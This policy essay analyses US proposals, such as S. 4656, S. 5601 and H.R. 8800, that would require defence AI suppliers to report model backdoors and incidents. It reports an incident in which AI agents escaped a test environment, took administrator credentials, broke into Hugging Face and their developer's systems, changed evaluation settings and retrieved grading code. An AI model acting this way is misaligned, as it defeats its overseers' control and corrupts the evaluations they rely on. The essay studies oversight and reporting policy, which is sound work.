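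The department would also keep using the model until day 8 at the earliest, unless the contractor warned it voluntarily. Section 3 of the bill would reduce the risk for the most dangerous uses. Before the department deployed AI to support lethal targeting, for example, a senior official would have to make sure that the department had fallback procedures for a compromised system. A unit that used the same model to plan deliveries might have no such procedures.

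### S. 5601: regular disclosure by the largest suppliers

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a second bill on 29 September. S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is mainly about employees who might steal or sabotage models. Banks warned the defence secretary in an October letter that an insider could insert backdoors capable of compromising defence systems, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

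This bill identifies the companies it covers by their size, so the Secretary wouldn't have to designate any models. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company must pass two tests:

- It has, or is seeking, defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total.
- It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting affiliated companies, or it uses a model from a company that did.

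Together, these tests cover the large developers and some companies that only build on their models. They include companies still bidding for a contract, whereas S. 4656 applies only once there is one. But a supplier with $60 million of defence contracts would have no duty under S. 5601, however capable its model was, though it would have to report under S. 4656 if the Secretary had designated the model.

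The department would have 180 days from enactment to write the detailed rules. Covered companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access to models and weights, secure their supply chains and prevent theft and tampering. They would also have to disclose known or suspected material incidents, including sabotage and manipulation, terms that would cover a planted backdoor. They would submit this information with each bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

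Because the bill uses the word "suspected", a company has less to gain from leaving a scanner's flag uninvestigated. If access logs showed that an unknown account had overwritten a checkpoint and a scan then flagged the model, the company would find it hard to deny suspecting anything. The certification also gives the duty some force, because knowingly making a false statement to the federal government is already a crime. The department would learn about weak access controls before anyone exploited them, but it would also be collecting the security arrangements of the largest AI companies in one place, where they would be an attractive target for spies.

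A 90-day cycle is too slow for an emergency, so the bill adds an urgent report. The Vanguard USA describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting any information, incident or development that presents an acute national security risk. The Secretary would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services Committees. Vincent also describes a deadline that The Vanguard USA doesn't mention. Contractors would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

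If Vincent's account is right, a contractor's week to report would start when it learned that the flaw was material. That trigger suits a backdoor or an access-control failure better than the "behavior" wording in S. 4656. But it could also reward a company for being slow to decide whether a flaw was material, unless the rules included a reasonable-person test. Much would also depend on the meaning of "acute". A backdoor that leaks passwords from an agent on a military network would surely qualify, but it is less clear that a dormant one in a memo-drafting tool would.

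### The House defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy, and Congress often uses it to pass measures that would be unlikely to pass on their own. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a permanent programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the defence department.

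The draft's definitions are broader than those in S. 4656. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or performs materially worse. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could affect a mission, create safety risks or lead to unauthorised behaviour. A backdoor would qualify as a vulnerability, although Wiley's account doesn't mention backdoors by name.

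The programme's main feature is a channel for protected disclosures, which members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at every level could use to report problems. It could cover people whom S. 4656 does not. Suppose a small company supplies fine-tuning examples to a developer, and one of its employees notices that a colleague has added the same odd phrase to hundreds of them. S. 4656 would not require the company to report this, but under H.R. 8800 the employee could tell the department directly.

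The protection is limited, however. Somebody who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". If a company reported that a former employee's account could overwrite its checkpoints, the department couldn't punish the company for reporting this, but could presumably still act on the poor access controls. Wiley warns that the wording may offer contractors less security than they hope.

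Wiley also found it unclear who would have to report and who could choose to. Its account gives no deadline for contractors. The programme would therefore give a supplier that discovers a backdoor a place to report it and some protection for doing so, but might not require the supplier to report it.

### Voluntary guidance, and reports to the Commerce Department

In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a milder measure as an amendment to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Secretary 180 days to publish guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. The guidance would cover staff vetting, access controls, auditing, monitoring and the detection of unusual activity. The Secretary would also have a year to assess the risks and update the guidance, and until 1 July 2028 to report to Congress.

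Jackson's definition of a covered contractor includes any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for the department and has access to the models or related systems, with no spending threshold or need for designation. This breadth places little burden on them, because the amendment expressly leaves them free to ignore the guidance and doesn't require them to report anything. The guidance could still be useful, since good access controls would prevent some backdoors, but the department wouldn't learn from it that a particular model had one.

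Under a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, also of Texas, reports would go to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. If a report concerned a backdoor in a model that the armed forces use, Commerce, like the EU's AI Office, would have to recognise that it mattered to the military and pass it on.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by 5 December. The Senate had referred both S. 4656 and S. 5601 to its Armed Services Committee, and there was no public sign that the committee had voted on either.

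H.R. 8800 had advanced furthest. The House passed it on 22 July with the AI reporting programme included, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The site's summary doesn't mention Jackson's guidance, and it is unclear whether the House adopted his amendment.

The Senate had its own defence bill, S. 4784. The Senate Armed Services Committee described a provision that would write the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with a central store of incident reports. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks has also spoken of a provision in the defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. But a vote to begin debate on S. 4784 failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal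 Year 2027* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on 27 July.

The November elections left little time to settle the differences. Democrats won control of both chambers, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. The main disputes were over the size of the defence budget and military action against Iran, not AI.

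On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thought the text could appear that weekend, though negotiations were continuing. Until the text appears, people outside the negotiations can't be sure whether it includes the House's reporting programme. Both chambers' bills contained some system for recording AI incidents, which makes it more likely that the final law will too.

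| Proposal | Who it covers | Duty to report a backdoor | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 | Suppliers of frontier models that the Secretary designates | Yes, within 72 hours or 7 days | With the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| S. 5601 | AI suppliers that meet the $100 million contract test and the $1 billion research test | Yes, if it is a material incident or an acute risk; 72 hours for acute risks | With the Senate Armed Services Committee |
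| H.R. 8800, section 1501 | Defence staff, contractors and subcontractors | Unclear | Passed by the House; final defence bill under negotiation |
| Jackson amendment | Contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for the department | No | Submitted to the House Rules Committee in June; adoption unclear |

Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The sponsors of S. 4656 and S. 5601 will then have to reintroduce them, unless negotiators add them to the year-end package. Gillibrand's party will control the Senate in the new Congress, which may improve the bills' chances, and reintroduction would let her correct the reference to subsection (b) and the overlapping deadlines.

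## When notice to a defence authority should be compulsory

The first reason to make notice compulsory is that the US armed forces rely heavily on a few AI companies. Emil Michael said in June that the number of federal employees using AI each month had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, Military Times reported. Users of GenAI.mil share a handful of models, so a backdoor in one could disrupt planning, logistics and office work at once, and the department couldn't quickly switch to another supplier.

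Senator Banks made a similar argument in his letter of 7 October to the defence secretary and the White House budget director. He called insider threats at AI companies "a direct risk to military operations", according to IANS. He wanted the department to find out how each developer guards against spies, which assets it considers most sensitive and how it controls employees' access to them. He cited the conviction in January of a former Google engineer who had stolen AI secrets to benefit businesses in China.

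That case involved theft, and nobody has publicly documented an insider planting a backdoor in a military supplier's model. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reported that in March Banks had asked a Pentagon committee to investigate what sabotage of a leading model might look like. His October letter asked only for closer oversight and information-sharing, but the bill he and Gillibrand had introduced a week earlier would create a duty to report.

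A supplier that finds a backdoor has several reasons to keep quiet. If it reports the backdoor, it could lose the contract, help its competitors and reveal that it broke its security promises. Keeping quiet is fairly safe, because a backdoor's effects can look like ordinary model errors.

Voluntary schemes are of some use. An executive order in June set up a clearinghouse through which developers can let the department scan their systems for software vulnerabilities before release. Michael said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all agreed to the idea. But a scan before release won't reveal a checkpoint that somebody overwrote last year, or a credential that leaks next month.

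### What OpenAI reported, and when

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the best recent example of what a company discloses when it has a choice. No outsider had planted a backdoor. The agents were taking hacking tests and broke out of the test environment to get help with them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
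|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages | An internal team noticed some of this around that date |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Investigators discovered this and took the server offline. Tests resumed on 7 July |
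| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alarm started an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Two groups of agents attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July. One used a published Linux flaw to escape from its container. The other found a signing key that earlier agents had left where anyone on the server could read it. It used the key to create new administrator credentials, then reached OpenAI's cloud systems and may have exposed some of them to the internet. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day. Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* reports that the attack targeted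 the automated systems that evaluate models. OpenAI says the attack didn't ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed, according to the same article.

OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection to Hugging Face, and its report describes the attack on its own systems in some detail. This counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. However, the public did not learn about the warning signs from May and June until late August, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

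The company also decided what outsiders would examine. It invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR (2026) confirms that its team concentrated mostly on that week and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The attack of 19 July therefore fell outside the main period under investigation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wants Congress to make reporting mandatory. He said he couldn't be sure the incident was unprecedented, because reporting "is still voluntary", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

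### Confirmed compromise or mere possibility

A law could require a report as soon as a backdoor is possible. The main argument is that confirmation may never come, because no practical test can rule out every backdoor. The department can also take minor precautions on suspicion alone, such as cutting an agent's access to passwords for a week. If it has to wait for proof, it may get the warning after somebody has used the trigger.

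The argument against compulsory notice is that the department would receive far too many reports. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, calls the definitions in the House defence bill "incredibly broad" and notes that they include harms the draft doesn't define. Wiley also says contractors might become more hesitant to show the government unfinished models.

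If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, even scanners with a 1% false positive rate would send the department about 100 false alarms along with the real warning. If an analyst needs a working day to check each report, checking them all would take about five months. The real warning could be anywhere in the queue, so it would wait ten weeks on average.

Requiring notice only when harm is confirmed would avoid this but exclude too many incidents. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted program image in Artifactory's storage with one that they controlled. The tampering was certain, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran the replacement, so there was no known harm. A department that relies on the developer's tests should still be told about an event like that.

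The duty to notify is better based on facts a company can check than on how worried the company is. Such facts include a trigger that works in repeated tests, a file changed without permission, and an account that was wrongly able to overwrite a checkpoint. A scanner's flag is only a prediction that such a fact exists, so the law should require the company to test the flag within a fixed time, perhaps a week.

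### Which models the duty should cover

A duty limited to models that the armed forces use would be easy to justify, produce fewer reports and keep the Pentagon out of civilian business. Under a broader duty, a European hospital that uses an American model might object if the supplier had to tell the Pentagon about a flaw before telling the hospital.

But attackers can also reach the military version through the general model it came from, or through the systems that train and test both. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty limited to models in military use would probably not have covered the attack.

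In a letter to the Treasury secretary in August, Senator Banks suggested that models known only to a company's staff may escape existing oversight, although they can already cause harm during testing. He called this the "undisclosed models loophole", quoting a think tank (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

S. 4656 would cover every model that a supplier develops or hosts, which is too broad. A sensible rule would cover only models that share weights, training data, credentials, or training and testing systems with one the department uses, because an intruder who reaches one of these models may be able to reach the military one.

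This limit would be harder to apply than a list of product names, because the supplier would need an accurate record of what its models share with each other. But the supplier needs that record anyway to find out which models a backdoor has spread to. The limit would probably cover the attack of 19 July if the department's version of ChatGPT depended on the same research systems. OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether it did.

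### Hours or days

Supporters of a short reporting deadline can cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went from running code in one small part of its systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A report after three days would have come too late to stop this, and even a 24-hour deadline would have been too long. In an attack this fast, the company has to contain the damage itself and telephone anyone in danger. A deadline matters more for a dormant backdoor, because the attacker may wait months before using it.

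Early reports can also leave out the most important fact. When OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, nobody there had connected the activity with Hugging Face. A report sent that day would have described a problem inside OpenAI, rather than the attack on another company that OpenAI could have reported a day later.

In an open letter in October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to short deadlines for a different reason. The draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any vulnerability that attackers were exploiting, when most would not yet have a fix. The experts warned that dozens of government agencies could get access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which hackers and spies would want to steal. They proposed that manufacturers report within 72 hours of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. The EU kept the 24-hour deadline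 but lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on for security reasons.

Their proposal needs some adjustment for backdoors. Waiting months for a clean replacement model would mainly help whoever planted the backdoor. But a protective measure usually exists from the first day, because users can withdraw the model or cut its network access. A 72-hour deadline for notice, counted from the discovery of a working trigger, is therefore defensible on the experts' reasoning.

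The first report can be short. To protect its users, the department needs the model's name, the file's hash, the systems affected and advice on what to switch off. It doesn't need the trigger in the same message. 24 hours is a reasonable deadline for such a short report if somebody is already using the trigger or the model supports a current military operation. A leaked credential that the company has already cancelled is less urgent, and a week would do.

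### Who should receive the report

The best argument for sending reports straight to a defence authority is that only the defence department knows where it uses each model. A civilian agency might treat a backdoor in a text-drafting model as minor, without knowing that an army unit uses that model to write orders. It would also have to pass the warning on, which takes time.

The best argument for a civilian agency is that most victims are civilians. OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user of another hosting service. CISA routinely warns such victims, while the Department of Defense has no particular reason to.

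A supplier may also distrust the department because it is a powerful customer. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Military Times reported that the company still had no Pentagon deal as of June. Any company in a dispute over contract terms might reasonably fear that the department would use a compulsory report to justify a similar label.

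The dispute didn't end all cooperation. In the same month, Michael praised Anthropic for agreeing to the pre-release scans. But those scans are voluntary, so a company can decide how much to show. Trust in the recipient matters more when reporting is compulsory, because the company no longer has that choice.

Sending every report to both authorities would prevent missed warnings but would store the same secrets in two places, and hackers target government databases of security weaknesses. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments that federal rules had required chemical plants to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took any of these documents, but it had to warn the plants that the documents might have been stolen.

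A supplier could reasonably send one short report to both authorities simultaneously and keep the trigger, the exploit code and the suspect file. Named investigators at either authority could examine these when they needed to. This reduces what a thief could steal. However, if the supplier is itself a suspect, CERT/CC should hold a copy of the evidence.

### Whether the recipient may exploit what it learns

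A defence authority that also attacks foreign networks may keep a reported flaw secret so that it can use it. The best-known example of the risk is EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept secret for years. It leaked in 2017, and within weeks criminals and foreign governments were using it, including in the WannaCry attack that shut down computers in British hospitals.

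China has gone furthest in making companies report flaws to the state. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products there have had to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also largely forbid researchers to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used worldwide, and reported it to the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly.

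*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shares such reports with other bodies. It also found that the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that carries out hacking operations, can get access to them. Microsoft said in 2022 that groups based in China were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that the new rule was a likely reason.

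This evidence is circumstantial. It shows that China's spies could use the reports and that attacks increased after the rule took effect, but it doesn't link a particular attack to a compulsory report. China's hackers were also becoming more skilful during those years. Even so, the danger described in the study is real, because the design of such a rule gives any agency with access to the reports a supply of unfixed flaws.

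In the United States, officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw the government knows about to the product's maker or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. They follow the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House described in a public charter in 2017. They disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, but the government didn't publish the number it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share disclosed.

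It is uncertain how well this process handles AI. Section 710 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the NSA's director 90 days to assess whether the process can deal with weaknesses in AI systems. The bill's definition of these weaknesses includes poisoning and attacks on access controls, so it would cover most backdoors. The director would also have to report whether the process would send makers an "unduly large volume of notifications". If the process proved inadequate and the public interest justified a review of these weaknesses, the director would have 30 days to set up a suitable procedure.

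Section 710 wouldn't clearly protect a contractor that reports a backdoor under a compulsory duty. The new procedure would be for flaws "identified by elements of the intelligence community", and here the contractor has identified the flaw. The section also doesn't require disclosure or forbid an agency to use what it learns. The NSA would run the review in consultation with the CIA and the FBI, which both have their own uses for secret flaws.

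One useful provision of the bill would require the NSA to tell Congress whether outsiders with AI tools now find and exploit flaws so quickly that the case for disclosure has changed. If several people will find the same flaw within weeks, an agency gains very little by keeping it secret and leaves its own country exposed. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 701 would also start a three-year trial in which the NSA shares information about threats with leading developers. Companies may be more willing to report if they receive such information in return.

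Compulsory reporting of a backdoor in an open-weight model could tempt a defence agency to keep the flaw secret. In ordinary software, a secret flaw gradually loses its value as users install the maker's fix. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a foreign army may run its copy for years on a closed network. An agency that learned the trigger from a report could keep using it against that copy, so it would have a reason to oppose any public warning. Hospitals and banks in its own country may be running the same model, and without a warning they might not know about the backdoor.

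The experts who wrote to the EU wanted the law to forbid agencies from using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack. A duty to report backdoors to a defence authority needs a similar ban, which the U.S. Senate's S. 4656 lacks. The armed forces would lose some opportunities under a ban, but they would gain more than they lost if it led suppliers to report sooner and in more detail. Agencies could also still look for flaws themselves.

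The ban would be hard to enforce because a company can't see what happens to its report inside a secret agency. The department could log everyone who opens the trigger or the suspect file, as a careful developer does for its own checkpoints, and an inspector general could check the log and report to Congress.

### Penalties and protection

A duty without a penalty is weak because silence is often the cheaper choice. Let C be what a report costs the company, q the chance that the department would find out anyway, and P the penalty for concealment. A company that considers only money stays silent if

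C > q·P.

If a report would cost $10 million in lost business and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper. If legal protection cuts the cost of a report to $1 million, the penalty only has to exceed $20 million. These figures are invented, but backdoors are hard to discover from outside, so the real chance of discovery is probably low and legal protection is likely to work better than penalties alone.

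Full immunity would go too far, because a company could leave its checkpoints unprotected for a year and escape all consequences by filing a report. The House defence bill risks the opposite error, because its protection for people who report in good faith is very narrow.

A 2022 US law on incident reports from critical infrastructure bars regulators from taking enforcement action against a company based on information they obtained only through its report, and it keeps the report itself out of court. Regulators can still act on evidence they find in other ways. A duty to report backdoors could offer the same protections, while imposing heavy penalties for concealing a backdoor, making false statements or destroying logs. It should also forbid the department to label a company a supply chain risk because of a prompt and honest report, unless an independent official agrees that the danger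 is still present.

Employees need protection too, because managers may prefer not to know that their company has a saboteur. The House bill's direct channel to the department would help.

### Three thresholds applied to three cases

The following thresholds require increasing certainty before a company has to report:

- **Low:** there is a credible possibility of a backdoor or of unauthorised access.
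- **Middle:** the company has reproduced a backdoor, or found an unauthorised change to a model, its data, or its training or testing systems.
- **High:** the company has confirmed the compromise of a model that the armed forces use.

The table shows what each would require.

| Case | Low | Middle | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed scanner flag on a downloaded model | Report | No report unless a test confirms it | No report | Middle |
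| Leaked credential that can overwrite checkpoints, with no sign of use | Report | No report | No report | Low |
| OpenAI's agents change evaluation settings | Report, possibly weeks earlier | Report | Probably no report | Middle |

A contractor downloads an open-weight model, and a scanner flags a possible backdoor. Under the low threshold, the department would receive every such flag, including false alarms. The high threshold would keep out the false alarms, but it would also let the contractor ignore the flag and deliver the model.

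The middle threshold works best if the law also sets a time limit for testing. When the scanner returns a phrase, the contractor can test it in an afternoon. If the test confirms a backdoor, the contractor has 72 hours to report it. Some methods return only a subject or a score, which is much harder to test. If the contractor can't explain such a flag after a week and the department is already using the model, the contractor should tell the department that the flag is unresolved.

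A password that can overwrite a supplier's checkpoints has been on a public website for three months, and the supplier finds no sign that anyone used it. The low threshold works better in this case because the exposure is certain, so the false alarms that scanners produce aren't a problem. The supplier knows which files were exposed and for how long, but not whether anyone used the password.

A finding of "no sign of use" is also only as reliable as the logs. If the password leaked on 1 March, the supplier found the leak on 1 June and the logs go back 60 days, they cover none of March. Matching hashes can fill this gap, but only if the supplier recorded them before the leak and kept them where someone with the password couldn't change them.

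OpenAI's experience shows that a credential nobody seems to be using can still matter. On 19 July, a signing key left over from earlier attacks gave administrator access to agents running on a different model. Until then, that copy of the key could have looked harmless.

The supplier should cancel the password, save the logs, check the hashes and then report within a week. The password will no longer work by then, so anyone who stole the report would learn little useful from it. The duty should apply only to credentials that could be used to change the weights, training data or testing systems of a model within its scope, because companies leak ordinary passwords too often for each leak to be worth reporting to a defence authority.

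Changing a model's evaluation settings can hide a backdoor, though it doesn't put one there. A developer decides whether to release a model partly on its test results, and military users rely on that decision. If somebody can alter how a test runs or is scored, a dangerous model could pass.

The high threshold would probably have required no notice. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, OpenAI says the evaluation records were unaffected in the end, and there is no public evidence that the agents altered a model the armed forces use. But an outsider with the same access could have done serious damage.

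The low threshold would have produced the earliest warning, perhaps by 30 June, three days after the alarm about network scanning. But OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so some scanning was to be expected, and its own staff didn't think the test had to stop. An official who received a report about the scanning would have had no obvious reason to disagree.

Under the middle threshold, the first report would have been due by 8 July, because investigators had found on 5 July that agents controlled Artifactory and had changed its configuration. This was three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The department couldn't have stopped the tests, but a senior person at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why the tests had resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders hadn't yet understood how significant it was that the agents were communicating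 with each other. A second report, on the attack of 19 July, would have been due by 22 July.

The middle threshold would have worked less well for the attack on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI couldn't have reported its agents' role before discovering it on 20 July, a week after they had finished.
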